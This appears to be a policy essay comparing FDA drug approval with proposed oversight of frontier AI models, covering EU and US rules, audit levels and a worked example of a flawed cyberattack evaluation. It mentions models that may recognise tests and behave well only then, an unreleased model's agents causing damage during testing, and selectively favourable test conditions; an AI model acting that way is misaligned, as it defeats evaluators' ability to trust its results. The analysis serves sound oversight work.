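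|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Before | Both, with data on each patient in the main trials | All of the sponsor's trials of the drug | The analysis, but not the trial | Usually, if the drug is approved |
| AI Act, Article 91 | After; earlier tests disputed | Documents, and run-level data on request | Those the Commission asks about | No | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 92 | After; earlier tests disputed | The model itself, with up to an employee's access | Those the evaluation needs | Yes | No duty to publish |
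| EU Code of Practice | By release | Summaries and at least five samples per evaluation | Those on systemic risks | Outside evaluators run their own | A summary at most |
| California SB 53 | By release, then about every three months for internal use | Summaries | Assessments of catastrophic risk | No | Yes, in the developer's words |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety protocols and incident reports | — | — | Yearly report by the state |
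| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | — | — | — | — |
| Federal executive order | Before wide release | What the developer offers | Those the government and developer agree on | Yes, on models offered | None for Fable |
| White House accord | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed |

Only the FDA routinely receives both a full list of studies and the data behind the main ones before a product goes on sale. The Commission could obtain equally detailed data about an AI model and run new tests, but it has to start an inquiry each time.

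By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only the first of its powers, the request for information. No evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93 or fine under Article 101 had become public. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra by September and was testing both. Since the Commission says it has sent the two companies only requests for information, ENISA's access probably rests on agreement rather than on Article 92.

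In the United States, California's reporting duties are in force and the federal government has tested models, but New York's law and Illinois's audits have not yet been put into practice. In Europe, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Four months into enforcement, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic many questions but has not publicly used its legal power to inspect a model.

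## Proposals to review AI models as medicines are reviewed

The AI laws passed so far usually let a developer release a model before answering a regulator's questions. Drug law requires the answers first, and several people have suggested doing the same for AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a critical essay, quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, as saying in 2026 that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". It notes that the president's chief of staff soon played down the remark. In October the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made the same proposal. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports his view that companies do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA, and that AI should have at least such a process.

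### A test and a veto

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what copying the FDA would involve. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Many rules contain only one of these two parts. For example, a 2023 US executive order required developers to report some test results but did not require them to get approval.

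The combination gives firms two reasons to test well. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable one needs the regulator's trust for its next application. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the regulator's decision.

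According to Carpenter and Ezell, review works for drugs because of conditions that took decades to develop. The regulated product is a molecule that is the same in every pill. Reviewers know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common they are. The FDA knows which companies develop drugs and when they run trials. A company could hardly sell an unapproved drug in secret, partly because insurers would not pay for it.

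### Where AI fits badly

An AI model is harder to define than a molecule. Its developer, and often its customers, can train it a little further or connect it to new tools, and any of these changes can make it more dangerous. A regulator that required a new approval for each change would receive more applications than it could handle, but one that reviewed only new base models could miss a dangerous change. Reports on differently modified models are also hard to combine, whereas the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug.

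The possible harms are also much less familiar. The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse, because it may cause harms nobody has imagined. Testers mostly look for dangers they can think of. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, financial regulators ran stress tests but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn, however, against imposing the strictest rules whenever someone can imagine a catastrophe.

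Unlike a failed drug, which stays on the shelf, an AI model can also cause harm before it goes on sale. Someone can steal it, and the attack on Hugging Face later showed that an unreleased model's agents can do damage during a test. Approval at the point of sale comes too late to prevent such harm, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether regulators should also have to approve large training runs or data centres. Because the harm can cross borders, strict rules in one country would only partly protect it if developers elsewhere escaped them.

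A regulator might know about a company but see only some of its tests, or approve a model but never see a modified version. It might also see every test and still be misled because the tests miss dangerous behaviour. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its demands once a drug is on sale. Five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies of new drugs approved in 2008. AI developers keep less consistent records than drug companies, and some internal tests may leave no detailed record. However, training a leading model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice the training.

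Carpenter and Ezell consider the most serious obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. The lack of indicators would remain even if a reviewer had every record. In a drug trial, the primary endpoint is usually an outcome patients care about or a measurement with a known link to one. A reviewer of an AI model can establish how many hacking tasks the model solved without knowing how much more likely the model makes an attack on a power grid.

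### What could be kept

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI models, but they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules first, as happened with drugs. The US law of 1906 let the government remove drugs from the market but not block new ones. The government gained that veto in the 1930s and began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Registering AI models and reporting incidents could similarly help regulators learn what to define and measure. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the drawback that the first severe AI accident might be hard to recover from. The American drug veto itself followed a scandal in which a medicine poisoned more than a hundred people.

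AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), based partly on a meeting of experts on drugs and AI, likewise neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. It finds the FDA's methods most suitable for particular applications, where a company makes a testable claim, such as that its hiring system picks suitable applicants. Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model in advance, so for such models the institute demands at least clear documentation, including of the training data.

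The institute also wants developers to prove that their products work, which most AI policy neglects. A regulator cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit. In red-teaming, the usual safety exercise, testers try to make a model misbehave. This provides no evidence of benefit, and the company often chooses the measures. The institute also values the FDA's own analyses of companies' data, which sometimes contradict the companies' conclusions, as they did for Relenza. It considers regulators most powerful before a product goes on sale, because large technology firms can budget for later fines.

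The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) goes further and applies the FDA's approach to general-purpose models themselves. In *An FDA for AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote the proposal. They want closer oversight for newer and riskier models, contact between developer and regulator throughout development, and wide access to information. A central body would review general-purpose models, and existing regulators would review the medical, financial or other products built on them.

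Their most important change is to move the burden of proof to the developer. Dunlop noted that when the British government's institute tests a model by agreement, its staff have to find the danger. Under an approval system, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. If records were missing, the developer would have to produce them or wait for approval. Stein accepted that the FDA's approach works mainly for risks that tests can reveal, so Carpenter and Ezell's second obstacle remains.

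### Audits with stated levels of confidence

Other proposals put inspectors inside companies without requiring approval for each release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a government scale of AI hazards, modelled on the scales used for nuclear sites and dangerous germs, and independent examiners to check the safeguards. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

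*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. It proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and state how much confidence each audit justifies. The plan has four levels, which differ mainly in what the auditor can see. Several of the researchers work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, so they have an interest in the idea.

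| Level | Length | Access | What it could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
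| 3, high | Years | All models, training data, detailed logs and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and his colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if investment began soon.

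The second level matters most for selective reporting, because its auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations. If a developer has run 40 evaluations and misreported two, an auditor who repeats five at random has a 24% chance of picking at least one of the two, and an auditor who repeats 20 has a 76% chance. Neither sample would include an evaluation the developer left off the list. Brundage and colleagues state that audits at this level assume the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

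They also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Refusal would then harm the company even without a veto, provided that customers, insurers or regulators act on the auditor's opinion.

### The critics' case, and the replies

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the heart drug propranolol to argue that regulatory delay does harm. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving this group of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials take the blame for a drug that harms people but seldom for deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented, so they tend to be too cautious. Any AI regulator with a veto would have the same incentive.

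The essay's comparison of timescales is less convincing. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and many AI models last only 10 to 15 months, but research and trials take up most of the drug's development time, and an AI test can finish in days. Still, a three-month review would take up a quarter of the life of a model that lasts a year.

Staged access can reduce the loss. Dunlop told Hendrix that researchers could use a model before the public does, and the essay accepts early access for people who defend computer systems. Reviewers could also begin their work during development, as the FDA's statisticians do. But staged access protects the public only if early users report problems and the developer can still withdraw the model, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the weights.

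The essay also argues that any safety review must count the benefits lost through delay. This is fair, and it strengthens the AI Now Institute's argument for testing usefulness, because nobody can weigh benefits that are supported only by the developer's claims.

Approval may also favour large firms, which can pay for lawyers and survive a delay. The AI Now Institute agrees that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition. A $1 million audit would add 0.5% to the cost of a $200 million training run, but 20% to a start-up's budget of $5 million. Dunlop replied that the price of data and computing power already keeps most firms out, and that regulators can help small ones, as the EMA does through a special office. Brundage's team would require the costlier audits only of the leading developers. That would spare most start-ups, though a small firm that built a very dangerous model would still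 need a thorough review. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator can supervise a few large firms more easily than many small ones.

Critics also fear arbitrary or political decisions. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval, but concedes that a formal process created by Congress would have to include published reasons, a right of appeal and decisions tied to specific risks. It thinks the current informal system is worse in these respects. This supports having written rules, although someone would still have to define "safe".

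Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, drawing on a Politico report, says that Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the government could stop a model only to prevent an imminent and foreseeable disaster, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Officials would have to persuade a federal judge. This would protect companies against arbitrary orders, but it would put the burden of proof on the government, and Anthropic would benefit from the change. Because the threshold describes a disaster rather than test results, a judge would still need to know which results make such a disaster likely.

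The draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the pay did not depend on the findings, but an evaluator could still lose the next contract over unfavorable findings. The FDA has a related problem, because fees from drug companies fund much of its reviewing and the companies have a say in its budget. For their third level, Brundage and his colleagues would not let the audited company pay the auditor.

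The critics also object on constitutional grounds that AI models produce speech, so requiring permission to release one might count as censorship in advance, which American courts rarely allow. The AI Now Institute lists this as an unresolved problem for any such law.

Developers who object to sharing data usually cite trade secrets and security. Transcripts of a successful cyberattack or of work on a dangerous virus could help criminals, and stolen weights would let them use the model without its safeguards. Brundage's team proposes that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers under confidentiality agreements, and that only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material. Companies already use similar arrangements when they inspect each other's books before a merger.

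Technical protection is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets each side hide its material from the other during a test, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Restricted access can also be slow, as the researchers who reanalysed Study 329 found. A secure room is adequate if auditors can search the records and run programs on them. They can then publish counts and conclusions without releasing the dangerous transcripts.

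### How a test of a model differs from a drug trial

Drug sponsors and AI developers both want to show large benefits and few harms. But the same AI skill can count as both a benefit and a harm. For example, the ability to find flaws in software helps companies secure their systems and criminals break into them. A developer therefore has reason to get the highest score it can on a coding test and a low score on a hacking test.

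A developer can make a model look more useful or less dangerous without altering a result. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a certain type of task at each attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer could allow ten attempts when it measures usefulness and one when it measures danger, and both figures would be correct. Short time limits, missing tools and careless prompts also make a model look safer. A reviewer should therefore check whether the model had too much help in tests of usefulness or too little in tests of danger.

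An approval can also go out of date. A drug stays the same after the FDA approves it, but a developer may change a model's instructions, filters or tools within days of a test. Brundage and his colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. At their second level, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. An FDA method for medical devices might help with frequent updates. Device makers can agree with the FDA in advance on which changes they may make later and how they will test them.

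A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might teach models to behave well during tests but not afterwards. Patients can also behave differently when they know they are in a trial, but drug trials have a comparison group that knows this too. Repeating the test won't help if the model recognises it every time. Reviewers would have to read the model's reasoning, which may not reveal everything, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use.

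AI reviewers have one advantage over medicines regulators because they can often repeat a test cheaply, as ARC Prize did with Astra. A reviewer who suspects a software fault can repair it and run the task again the same day. A medicines regulator could not do the same for RECORD, where doctors may have failed to report heart attacks.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards unless the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate is below 20%. The model attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 12. The upper limit is 19.8%, so the developer reports that the model has passed.

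A reviewer then obtains the run-level data. Among the tasks the developer had counted as failures, software faults made ten impossible, for instance because the computer the model was supposed to attack never started. The model refused to attempt another 15.

| Tasks counted | Solved | Success rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 19.8% |
| Without the 10 broken tasks | 12 | 13.3% | 21.9% |
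| Without the broken and refused tasks | 12 | 16.0% | 25.9% |

The broken tasks should not count, because they give no information about the model's ability. Leaving them out is enough to raise the upper limit above the threshold. Even with them included, one more success among the 100 tasks would have raised the limit to 21.0%. The table uses the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate an interval for a percentage. Another standard method, Clopper-Pearson, gives an upper limit slightly more than 20% for the developer's own figures, so the model would have failed by that method even if nobody had looked at a transcript.

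Whether to exclude the refusals depends on what the reviewer wants to know. To measure how the released product responds to a request made once, the reviewer should count refusals as results, which makes the success rate 12 out of 90. But a determined user may rephrase the request until the model no longer refuses.

If the question is what the model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards, a refusal is closer to a missing measurement. Excluding the 15 refused tasks assumes that the model would have solved them at the same rate as the other 75. It may have refused the tasks it understood best, or tasks that were too hard for it. The true rate across the 90 working tasks could be from 13.3%, if the model would have solved none of the refused tasks, to 30%, if it would have solved them all.

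An AI reviewer can do better than guess by running the 15 tasks on a version of the model without safeguards, like the one OpenAI gave METR. This substitute is imperfect because the training that removes refusals can also change the model's abilities. The developer should still set the rule on refusals before the test, since otherwise it can choose whichever rule gives the better result. In this example, the choice of rule does not affect the verdict because both counts exceed the threshold.

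Repeating the evaluation with the same software would not have revealed the error, because the same ten tasks would have failed again and the auditor would have confirmed a score of about 12%. An auditor who read five randomly chosen transcripts, the minimum in the EU's Code of Practice, would have had a 42% chance of seeing a broken task. Reading the transcripts of all 88 unsuccessful runs would have revealed all ten broken tasks. If the test had measured usefulness, the developer's own engineers would probably have read those transcripts, because the faults were lowering a score they wanted to raise.

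Published results seldom contain enough detail for such a check. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the public reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases. The developers may have the missing details in their own files, so a reviewer has to know what to ask for. To find the error in the invented example and judge its importance, a reviewer would need:

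- a dated list of every evaluation the developer started, including those it abandoned, to see whether it ran the hacking test more than once;
- the analysis plan, with the 20% threshold, the formula for the interval and the rules for faults and refusals, and the date of every change to it;
- the 100 tasks and the program that scores them, to check that each task was possible to solve;
- the full transcript of every attempt, including the model's reasoning where it exists, the commands it gave and the error messages it received;
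- the score for each attempt, with a code that separates a failed attempt from a refusal or a fault, and a note of any score that someone changed by hand;
- the test set-up, including the prompts, tools, time limits, number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on;
- the exact version of the model tested, the version released and a record of the changes between them;
- permission to run the repaired tasks again, and to run the refused ones on a version without safeguards.
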